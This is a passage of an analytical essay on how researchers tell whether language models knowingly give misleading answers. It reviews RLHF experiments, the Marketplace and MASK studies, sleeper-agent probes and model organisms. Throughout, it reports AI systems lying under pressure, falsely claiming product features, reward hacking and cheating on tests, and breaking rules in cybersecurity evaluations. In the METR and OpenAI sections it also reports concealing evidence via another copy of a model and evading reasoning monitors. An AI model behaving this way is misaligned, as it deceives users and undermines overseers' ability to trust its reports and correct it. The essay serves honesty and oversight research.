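Even imperfect reports of ignorance can be valuable. Suppose the history model, which gets 60 of 100 questions right, learns to say "I don't know" on 30 of the 40 questions it would get wrong and on 6 of the 60 it would get right. It then answers 64 questions and gets 54 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 84%, even though it has learned no history. Its users get 10 wrong answers instead of 40, but they also lose 6 right ones.

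These admissions are hard to get. Most evaluations give "I don't know" no reward or a negative one, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out, so models score better by guessing. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites findings that models trained to be helpful suppress refusals even on unanswerable questions, and that training for reasoning makes them worse at declining to answer. Developers can train a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, but according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), the trained model may refuse too often or still invent answers. A model may also be wrong about its own ignorance. The referee who imagines a bribe is confident in his mistaken call, and honestly reporting that confidence would only make the call more persuasive.

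A model may also know what its evaluators accept, even if it doesn't know the answer. Harris and colleagues use this knowledge by attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example. Afterwards, they describe a stricter evaluator than any in training and rely on the model to adjust. In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Training rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, by an amount that varied with how suggestible the evaluator was. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With accurate descriptions in training and a strict evaluator described afterwards, it accepted an average of 21.6%. Shuffled descriptions gave no benefit. The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in three.

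This experiment doesn't show that the method helps a model that doesn't know the correct sum and so can't give it. The underlying idea could still help in that case. If a model has learned to invent page references because contractors like them, it has information about a weakness in the contractors' judgment, however much or little history it knows. If a laboratory could get the model to report that weakness, the laboratory could correct the evaluation.

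### Subtler misreports

Another objection is that better evaluation might remove crude misreports but leave a model that knows the truth with subtler ones. After a failed installation, an assistant could admit the failure, claim success, or describe only the steps that worked. Suppose evaluators approve 60% of admissions, 80% of false claims and 75% of selective reports. The laboratory then gives them a tool that checks each statement against the log. Approval of false claims drops to 10%, but approval of selective reports drops only to 70%, because every statement in them is true.

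The average approval rate for the two misreports has fallen from 77.5% to 40%, well below the 60% rate for admitting the failure. But training still favours omission, which is approved 70% of the time. For training to favour honesty, the honest answer must earn a higher reward than the most successful misreport the model can find, not just the average one. The laboratory can either lower the reward for that misreport or raise the reward for the honest answer.

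A model that knows about the failure can work out which steps to leave out. A model that doesn't know can still learn a persuasive style, but it cannot deliberately avoid revealing a fact it doesn't have. Better evaluation is therefore less reliable when a model misreports knowingly, although it still helps wherever it removes the misreports that earn the most reward.

Readouts also have this problem if the laboratory trains against them. A probe whose output feeds into the reward becomes another evaluator, and training can exploit its mistakes. Dingeto accepts that a model trained to disguise what it recognises can defeat the forensic-style readout.

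The asymmetry survives these objections if it applies to particular facts rather than whole models. Extracting an answer is worth the effort only when the model knows more about that fact than the evaluator does. Getting the model to admit ignorance, or to report what evaluators wrongly accept, can be worthwhile even when it has no answer to give. Better evaluation can reduce misleading answers whether or not the model knows the truth, provided that it rewards honesty more than any misreport. When the model knows a fact that no available evaluator can check, the laboratory can't rely on better evaluation to meet that condition and has to depend on extracting what the model knows.

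## An experiment in which the model often could not know the answer

It can be hard to tell whether a misleading model knew the truth, even long after the experiment. Wen and colleagues presented their 2024 results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In a reanalysis published by ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found that the model had not received enough of the text to know the right answer to most of the reading questions.

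### Reading questions and programs

The experiment used two small models, each with seven billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as GPT-3. One answered questions from QuALITY, a collection of passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (the fragments in which a language model reads and writes text). Wen and colleagues kept two possible answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The other model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

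The team trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on answers and arguments of the same kind. The "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to a request and pick the better one.

The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people judged programs in a pilot study. People typically wrote two or three simple tests and trusted the result. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts. The team counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests, but this measure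 had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read in full. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

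| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a harder mix of questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's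 programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but its earlier fabrications were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake.

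### How much of the story the model saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the original code already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. A model working from the passages should not have done this, so they checked what the code fed into the model.

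They found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It could therefore judge whether an argument sounded convincing, but not whether the story supported it. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. A reader of the original paper could hardly have noticed that the reward model lacked the story, because the paper's table of training data lists no story among the inputs of either the task-specific reward model or the model in training, which did receive it.

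To find out how much this mattered, the researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still settled the question. In 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the highest accuracy the model could have reached. Suppose it answers correctly whenever the shortened story settles the question, which is 12% of the time, and guesses between two answers otherwise:

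0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56.

So even a model that made perfect use of its input would have answered correctly only about 56% of the time (57% if the share of unsettled questions is 86%). This is the information limit from the previous section, applied to a two-choice test.

The estimate assumes that GPT-4o judged the stories correctly. GPT-4o read fairly well, picking the right answer from the full text 92–95% of the time. The estimate also assumes that the tested model saw the same shortened stories and had no clues on the unsettled questions. That last assumption is probably too strict. GPT-4o had to say whether the shortened story settled the question unambiguously, and a story that doesn't can still make one answer more likely. The wording of the answers might also give clues. If such clues let the model guess right on 60% of the unsettled questions instead of 50%, the ceiling rises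 to about 65%.

The original model was correct about 52% of the time before training and 50% after it. If the 56% ceiling is roughly correct, training could have added at most about four points of accuracy. But a more convincing argument could raise the reward on every question. For most questions, this was an extreme case of noisy-observer exploitation, because the human evaluators had the whole passage and therefore better access to the truth than the model did.

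### The corrected run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training with three changes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Since Llama 2, the original model, could take in at most 4,096 tokens, they replaced it with Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000. They also rewrote the prompts. The model now reasoned before choosing an answer, instead of choosing first and arguing afterwards. The reward model's instructions now emphasised quotations that matched the story word for word.

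With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. The paper's appendix on the training curves instead gives a rise from 36% to 70%. A model guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, so the 36% is probably low because many responses ended before giving an answer. The paper reports a temporary increase in such responses early in training. The 49% is its figure for the model before reinforcement learning, and is the figure to compare with the original 52%.

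An accuracy of 72% is well above both estimates of the ceiling, so the model must have been using the restored text. But the newer model and new prompts might have contributed too. To separate these effects, the team ran an ablation, which undoes one change and keeps the others. They again gave the model the shortened stories and the reward model no story, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts.

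| Run | Stories | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened or missing | Llama 2, original prompts | About 50% | Yes |
| Corrected | Complete | Llama 3.1, new prompts | About 72% | No |
| Ablation | Shortened or missing | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Little better than chance | No |

The last two rows differ only in the stories, so the stories account for most of the gain in accuracy. They do not explain why the original reward hacking, the three researchers' term for rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared. It was already absent in the ablation, even though the model still lacked the text it needed. The newer model, the new prompts, or both must have made the difference, and no run separates them. The summary of the reanalysis attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text, but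 the ablation does not support so strong a claim, because it shows that missing text was not sufficient for the effect, though it may have been necessary.

The ablation also can't show whether the stories mattered more to the model or to the reward model, because the team removed and restored them for both at once. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the team had the budget for only one run at a time.

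A larger gap is that nobody repeated the human study. The reanalysis measured accuracy and the reward model's scores, but not how often people would approve the new model's wrong answers. A model with 72% accuracy is still wrong 28% of the time, and training could have made its wrong answers more persuasive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reply that a model must learn to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. Their argument is plausible, and the original paper makes a similar one, but their definition of reward hacking requires accuracy to fall. A model whose accuracy stayed level while its arguments became more convincing would not meet that definition but could still mislead more people.

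The reanalysis is weakest on programs. The code limited each prompt to 384 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll estimate that about 35% of whole prompts, which contain the problem and its tests, exceeded this limit, and they count roughly 30% of problem descriptions as too long by themselves. They also point out that the limit on program length, also 384 tokens, might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow. But they didn't retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The rise in false positives on programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%, is therefore the part of the original result that has held up best.

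### The original team's reply

The original team stands by its claim. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the team regards the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. The reward model was meant to represent people who have too little time to check a long article, and earlier research on supervising models had also used judges who could not see the full text. The team describes the trained model as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately train to show a fault so they can study it.

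The team denies that this makes the deception intentional. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded it specifically for deception. Many ordinary rewards have flaws that a model can exploit, and the team argues that using one is not the same as asking for misbehaviour. People also differ enough from reward models that a model can learn to exploit a reward model without being able to fool people, yet this one did fool them. The team defends the shortened stories on the grounds that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. The leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies may not, so it is useful to know what happens when they train on shortened ones. The team adds that intention is a matter of degree, and accepts that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

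Much of this is reasonable. A laboratory could easily make the same mistakes without wanting a deceptive model, and the result would be just as misleading. The comparison with hurried people is less convincing, because the human evaluators had the story and could look up at least some of the evidence, while the reward model could look up none. The evaluator's lack of time also doesn't justify withholding the story from the model. The only defence of that choice is cost, which applies to developers whose training documents are too long for their budget.

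The dispute is partly about what the paper claimed. Wen and colleagues wrote that they were studying misleading behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", unlike earlier experiments that had induced it on purpose. Readers of that description would not have expected the model to lack the text it was arguing about. The reading results are good evidence that training can produce persuasive bluffs when neither the model nor its reward model can check the answer, but poor evidence of how often this happens when training supplies the relevant text.

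### Two explanations for the failed probe

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the wrong answers from the model's internal activity. The AI company Anthropic had developed the method in 2024 to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On a sleeper agent that wrote flawed code, the probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would score 50%, and the probe did little better than that on the model trained with RLHF.

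The missing stories probably don't explain this failure, even though a model that hasn't seen the evidence has no answer for a probe to find, because the probe probably wasn't applied to the reading model. The paper never quite states which task it used, but it describes the earlier success as detecting incorrect programs and gives "correct or incorrect programs" as its example of what the probe examined. If the probe was used on the programming task, the 86–88% figure has no bearing on it, because about two-thirds of the programming prompts were complete.

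The programming model might still have had nothing inside it to read, because it may have been unable to tell that its programs were wrong. The starting model solved about 35% of the problems when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tested it. A program that fails one test out of 34 counts as wrong, and a small model that overlooked an unusual case while writing a program may have no internal sign of the mistake.

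But the method could also have caused the failure. Anthropic built its probe to predict when a sleeper agent would switch behaviour, and trained it on pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. Wen and colleagues describe a pair about whether the model is a helpful AI. Neither question has much to do with whether a program handles an empty list correctly.

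The method could still succeed on a sleeper agent, because a sleeper agent has to detect the trigger to act on it. A probe that picks up the switch to the harmful mode will also pick out the flawed programs, even if the model has no representation of which programs work. The RLHF-trained model had no trigger or separate harmful mode. It had learned to write programs in one way, whether the result was right or wrong.

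The team replaced the simple probe with a small neural network, searched over many settings and reported the best score. A poor choice of settings is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's failure, but searching over settings cannot correct for training a probe on the wrong distinction. The experiment lacked a comparison on programs that the model demonstrably knew to be wrong. If the probe had failed on those programs too, the method would have been at fault. If it had succeeded on them and failed on the rest, the model's ignorance would have been the better explanation.

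Without that comparison, the mismatch between the probe and the task is enough to explain the result, so the failure is only weak evidence about what the model knew. It does support Wen and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a detector which works on deliberately induced deception may not work on misleading answers that arise in training.

### The remedy this case called for

A laboratory that found these misleading answers to reading questions should have checked the model's input before looking for hidden knowledge. Printing a few prompts in full would have taken little effort and shown that the stories broke off after a page or so. The obvious remedy was to supply the rest. The reward model also needed the story, so that it would no longer score an invented quotation as highly as a real one.

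The answer format also needed changing. The model had to choose an answer and defend it, so it could not earn a reward by reporting that the text didn't settle the question, even though that would have been the honest response to most of the questions.

On those questions, elicitation could get little more from the model than such an admission. The model may well have registered that a quotation it invented was not in its input, in which case it was misreporting its evidence even though it didn't know the answer. A good enough probe might have caught that, but a program that searches the story for the quoted words would do so more easily and reliably.

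For programs, the evidence favours stricter tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed all the tests, correctness rose, as already described. False positives also increased far less than under the two-test reward, and the evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. This remedy did not depend on whether the model had recognised its own mistakes. A better probe would have relied on the model recognising them, and nothing in the experiment gave reason to expect that it did.

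## How to find out whether a model knows

A laboratory can't directly check whether a model knew its answer was wrong, so it can only change the conditions and see whether the answer improves. For example, it can add the relevant fact to the prompt, repeat the question when the model has no reason to mislead, or ask the model afterwards whether it did what the user wanted. Each test can wrongly suggest that the model knew, or fail to detect that it did.

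### Supplying or withholding a fact

Running the same task with and without a fact in the prompt shows whether a model misleads people only when it lacks the fact.

Liang and colleagues designed their shopping experiment, Marketplace, this way. The customer sees only the prices of three products, while the assistant also has a list of their features. The team made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, 3,600 in all, marking the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. Another language model classified the assistant's claim about that feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF for user satisfaction.

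| Entry in the assistant's list | Claimed the feature was present, before → after | Claimed it was absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before RLHF, the assistant claimed that an absent feature was present only 11.8% of the time, so it could usually use its list. After RLHF, the rate rose to 67.9%, even though the list was the same. An older model, Llama-2-7b, showed a similar rise, from 18.8% to 70.9%.

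When the entry was unspecified, the assistant could only guess. In one conversation, the list didn't specify whether the cheapest microwave oven had a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer that this was unclear. After RLHF, it claimed that all three ovens had the button and recommended the cheapest. It could not have known whether the cheapest oven had the button, but its prompt showed that the entry was unspecified.

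Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increases false claims more when the truth is unknown, which holds in percentage points but not in relative terms. The rate of false claims rose by 63.6 percentage points for unspecified features and 56.1 for absent ones. But false claims became nearly six times as common for absent features, compared with about four times for unspecified ones.

The trained assistant still used its list to some extent. The statistical association between the entries and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the assistant claimed the feature equally often whatever the entry was.

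Giving a model a fact doesn't guarantee that the model knows it. The model may overlook a line in a long prompt or, as Cooney and colleagues point out, may not fully adopt a statement that it finds implausible. This is less of a worry in Marketplace, because the results before RLHF show that the model could read such lists. A model may also know a fact that was withheld, if it can infer it from other clues, such as a suspiciously low price.

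### Reading belief from answer probabilities

RLHF might have changed what the assistant believed about the products, in which case its false claims would be honest mistakes. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no. A language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text before it writes one. The team used these probabilities to estimate how strongly the assistant believed the product had the feature.

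The measured beliefs shifted far less than the claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it, so most of its claims about absent features look like knowing misreports.

To measure how closely claims follow beliefs, the team introduced the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

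The model's belief p in a statement is the probability it assigns to the statement being true. The average belief is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, the share of statements the model claims are true is q, and the correlation between beliefs and claims is r.

Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to each of two features being present and 0.1 to each of two others. The average belief is 0.5 and σ is 0.4. The index then depends on what the assistant claims:

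| Claims | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| Present for the two likely features, absent for the two unlikely ones | 1 | 0 |
| Absent for the two likely features, present for the two unlikely ones | −1 | 0 |
| Present for one likely and one unlikely feature, absent for the rest | 0 | 1 |
| Present for both likely features and one unlikely one, absent for the last | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A sincere assistant and a consistent liar both score 0, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes them. If the assistant claimed that all four features were present, the index would be undefined, because there would be no negative claims to average.

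The index also doesn't measure whether a model's beliefs are true. An assistant with entirely mistaken beliefs scores 0 if it reports them faithfully, and a score near 1 shows only that a model's claims don't follow its beliefs. To find out whether a model knows the truth, a laboratory therefore also has to compare the model's beliefs with the facts.

RLHF raised the index by 0.285 on the original Marketplace scenarios. The paper also reports scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on other scenarios, but these don't fit its formula. For instance, GPT-4o-mini's reported correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52, but the paper prints 0.952.

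Answer probabilities can mislead. The belief question in Marketplace allowed only yes or no, so an assistant that had correctly registered an entry as unspecified could not report this. A model may also favour an option because of its label or position. The model in the reading experiment almost always gave the same letter. Swapping the options can reveal this kind of bias. If "yes" gets 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the model is responding mostly to position.

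A model's reply to a direct question is also an output that training can change. If a laboratory trained a model to deny a fact whenever asked about it, the probability of "yes" would likely fall even if the model still represented the fact elsewhere.

### Asking again without the pressure

In Marketplace, the researchers chose what the assistant knew. Researchers can't do this for facts a model learned in pretraining, so they first have to find out what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this by asking the model about the same fact with and without an incentive to lie.

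Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. The team also asks about the fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares the positions.

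For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure in its neutral answers but writes 4% under pressure is lying about something it knows. A model that gives 9% with and without pressure is honest but inaccurate. If a model's neutral answers disagree with one another, it has no belief by this test, and its statement under pressure doesn't count as a lie.

MASK scores honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. A lie in MASK can therefore contradict a false belief, in which case the model didn't know the truth. But highly capable models had accurate beliefs in more than 70% of cases, so many of their lies must have contradicted accurate beliefs.

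Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or earlier. Among the ten leading models they compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

Larger models may score lower without being more inclined to lie, because they also passed the consistency checks more often, and MASK only counts an answer as a lie if the model passes them. A small model that gives a different answer each time gets no credit for accuracy, but it can't be marked as dishonest.

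The method assumes that the neutral question removes the incentive to lie. If a model has learned to hide a fact from everyone, it will hide it in the neutral answers too, and MASK will record the false answer as an honest mistake. A pressure prompt can also change what the model believes, for instance by mentioning new evidence. MASK excludes such prompts, along with obvious fiction, in which a false statement deceives nobody.

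In one kind of MASK example, the prompt supplies the facts. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples need no neutral questions because the model has already been told the truth. They therefore work much like Marketplace's absent features.

These results show that models can contradict what they know when a prompt pressures them to. They reveal much less about ordinary wrong answers, because in MASK the pressure comes from the prompt. To test an ordinary wrong answer the same way, a laboratory would have to guess what made the model give it, then ask again without that influence.

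### Looking for hidden ability

Some models fail direct questions, even neutral ones, but can produce the right answer under other conditions. One way to check whether a model can do this is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words. If 3 of 100 attempts at a programming problem succeed, the model has some ability to solve it, but it may not be able to tell which three programs work.

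With short answers, luck is a serious problem. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

A laboratory should therefore check whether the right answer appears more often than it would by guessing, not just whether it appears. Sampling can also miss knowledge. *Inside-Out* found models that ranked the right answer highest but almost never wrote it.

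Another way is to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on questions whose answers people have checked. The laboratory then tests it on different questions. Suppose the history model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on events that none of the new examples mention. The examples are very unlikely to have taught it those dates, so it probably knew many of them already.

This inference is weaker for skills. A few hundred worked sums may teach a model to add, as well as encourage it to use what it already knew. Giving the same examples to a model that lacks the ability shows how much they teach. If fine-tuning brings no improvement, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may have been too few or badly chosen.

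Fine-tuning can also reverse training that taught a model to hide a belief. Cooney and colleagues warn that the examples used for this may put the belief back into the model. They raise a similar concern about writing the start of the model's answer for it. Starting with "The answer is" probably doesn't change the model's beliefs, but supplying part of the answer may.

Showing that a model has a hidden ability isn't enough to show that it knowingly gave a wrong answer. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contains a password. Better performance with the password shows that the model has the ability, but without the password it may produce weak answers without ever working out the right ones.

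### The difficulty of proving a contrary belief

Most of the seven families of model organisms that Cooney and colleagues examined came with little evidence that the models believed something contrary to their answers. This makes them harder to classify than one would expect, given that researchers train model organisms to give false answers on purpose.

The developers of three model families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One set was trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

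For some other families, developers had looked for a belief, but their evidence allowed another explanation. Models in one family give hints about a secret word without saying it. The training examples never contain the word, but their hints point clearly to it. A model might still learn which hints to give without representing the word.

The Gender Secret models, which hide a belief about the user's gender, were a partial exception. Their original developers had shown that the belief affected answers to new questions. But in further tests by Cooney and colleagues, the original model trained to believe the user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time.

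Cooney and colleagues' own versions, such as the one that translated the bakery sentence into French, showed the intended belief in 60% of new cases with one base model and 78% with a later one. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because it could answer some questions without using that belief. A model they trained to hide its mathematical ability reasoned about hiding it on 94% of unfamiliar mathematics questions.

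All such work is circular, because researchers must show what a model believes to establish that it is lying, and showing this is already a form of lie detection. Any collection of verified lies therefore contains only lies that some existing method can expose. Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs mainly by reading the models' written reasoning. A detector that read this reasoning did best of those they tested, partly because they had used the same reasoning to choose the examples. Lies from a model that concealed its beliefs from every available test would never enter the collection, though a laboratory would probably most want to catch such a model.

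A test that finds knowledge is stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model uses a belief in translations, states it in its reasoning and denies it only when asked directly, ignorance is unlikely to explain the denial. If every test finds nothing, the model may be ignorant or the tests may be too weak. A laboratory can roughly gauge how weak they are by putting facts in the prompt and running the tests on cases where the model misreports those facts. If the tests miss these cases, finding nothing elsewhere gives little reason to believe that the model is ignorant.

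### What models do and report when they cheat

Much of the evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones, comes from tests of programming and hacking. In these tests, models sometimes exploit the scoring or break the rules instead of doing the task. The wrong answer is a program or result that appears to complete the task, and the question is whether the model knew this wasn't what the user wanted.

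METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes in detail what a model said about its own cheating. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a standard calculation. Instead, o3 wrote a program that searched for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

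Asking a model about the problem afterwards shows only that it can recognise the problem when someone points it out. The model might not have considered the user's intention while writing the program. In this case, o3's comments in the code explained the shortcut, so it had represented how the shortcut worked when it wrote the code. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely.

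METR also found support in o3's written reasoning. OpenAI ran a METR classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries and shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. The flagged cases contained explicit reasoning about exploiting the tasks, much like the explanations in o3's output.

Other cases were less clear. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did follow the user's intention. On one task, models often used forbidden operations, and METR couldn't tell whether they had forgotten the rule or were breaking it for a higher score. On another, a model tried to read answers that it wrongly believed were stored on the computer, but it may still have known that reading them would be cheating.

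A year later, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if it counted as success.

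METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents OpenAI reported to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Concealment is better evidence of knowledge than cheating alone, because a model has to recognise that there is something to hide. But METR reported no follow-up questions like those it had put to o3, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was done knowingly.

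The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked several recent models about their cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by attacking a simulated computer system. The rules limit what it may attack. Every model AISI examined broke these rules at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they called it wrong less than half the time.

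Models often described the forbidden action as allowed, and AISI accepts that this may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Models in these tests are told to hack one system but not another, so the boundary is easier to mistake than in METR's timing example. But a denial could also be another misreport, and the answer alone doesn't show which it is.

The models' written reasoning didn't always show whether they knew, either. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, which is strong evidence that they knew. In many other cases, the reasoning didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons to suit the task, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, so there was usually no written evidence of whether it knew that the action broke the rules.

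This test has since become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also said that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions.

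The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, and found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Even so, the evidence of evasion makes reasoning with no sign of misbehaviour a weaker indication of ignorance for Astra than for earlier models, though it doesn't show that Astra conceals what it knows in ordinary use.

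### Which failures look informed

The table groups the failures by whether the model seems to have known the truth or, where it cheated, whether it knew that the user didn't want what it did. Researchers went looking for most of these failures, so the number in each group doesn't show how common such failures are in everyday use.

| Failure | Did the model know? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant claims an absent feature | Mostly yes | The fact was in its prompt, and measured belief shifted far less than its claims |
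| Model contradicts its accurate neutral answers in MASK | Probably yes | It gave the right answer consistently without the pressure |
| o3 returns the scoring system's own answer | Yes | It described the shortcut and denied that it followed the user's intention |
| Shopping assistant claims an unspecified feature | No, though it could have known that the entry was unspecified | The fact was missing from its prompt |
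| Model argues for wrong answers about shortened stories | Mostly no | The text it received usually didn't settle the question |
| Model trained with RLHF writes programs that fail hidden tests | Undecided | The failed probe may have been looking for the wrong thing |
| Models break the rules in cybersecurity tests | Undecided overall | Some reasoned about cheating first, while others may have misread the rules |
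| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in METR's tests | Undecided overall | It sometimes concealed misbehaviour, but METR reported no follow-up questions |

Further tests could resolve some of the undecided cases. For the faulty programs, a laboratory could show the model what it wrote in a new conversation and ask which programs would pass every test. If the model can't pick out the faulty ones, it probably didn't know about the mistakes when it wrote them. If it can, it is able to find such mistakes, but it may not have looked for them while writing.

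For the cybersecurity tests, the laboratory could state each boundary plainly and have the model repeat it before starting. If the cheating mostly stopped, the model had probably misunderstood the boundaries. If the model repeated a boundary correctly and then crossed it, clearer instructions would probably not help.

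## Better graders, held-out tests and trained evaluators

A laboratory can improve its evaluation before it finds out whether its model knew the truth. The reward for a wrong answer in training depends on how often the evaluator accepts it and how the scoring treats rejected answers. More tests, better-informed people and model critics can make the evaluator less likely to accept a wrong answer, and a different scoring rule can make a rejected answer score lower than an admission of ignorance.

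### Visible and held-out tests

Suppose a wrong program has a 20% chance of failing each test, independently of the others. If the reward requires passing every test, the program earns it 64% of the time with two tests (0.8²) and about 11% of the time with ten (0.8¹⁰).

These figures apply before the model has trained against the tests. Training favours any program that passes the two visible tests, including one that handles only the cases they check. Eventually almost every wrong program may pass both, so passing them is then hardly any evidence that a program works. Ten other tests not used in the reward may still let through only about 11% of wrong programs.

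These ten are held-out tests. They don't reduce the reward for wrong programs, but the laboratory can use them to measure how far the reward differs from actual correctness. If 95% of programs pass the visible tests and only 40% pass the held-out ones, the grader probably needs repair. The laboratory could add the ten tests to the reward so that bluffing earns less reward, but it would then need new held-out tests to check the result.

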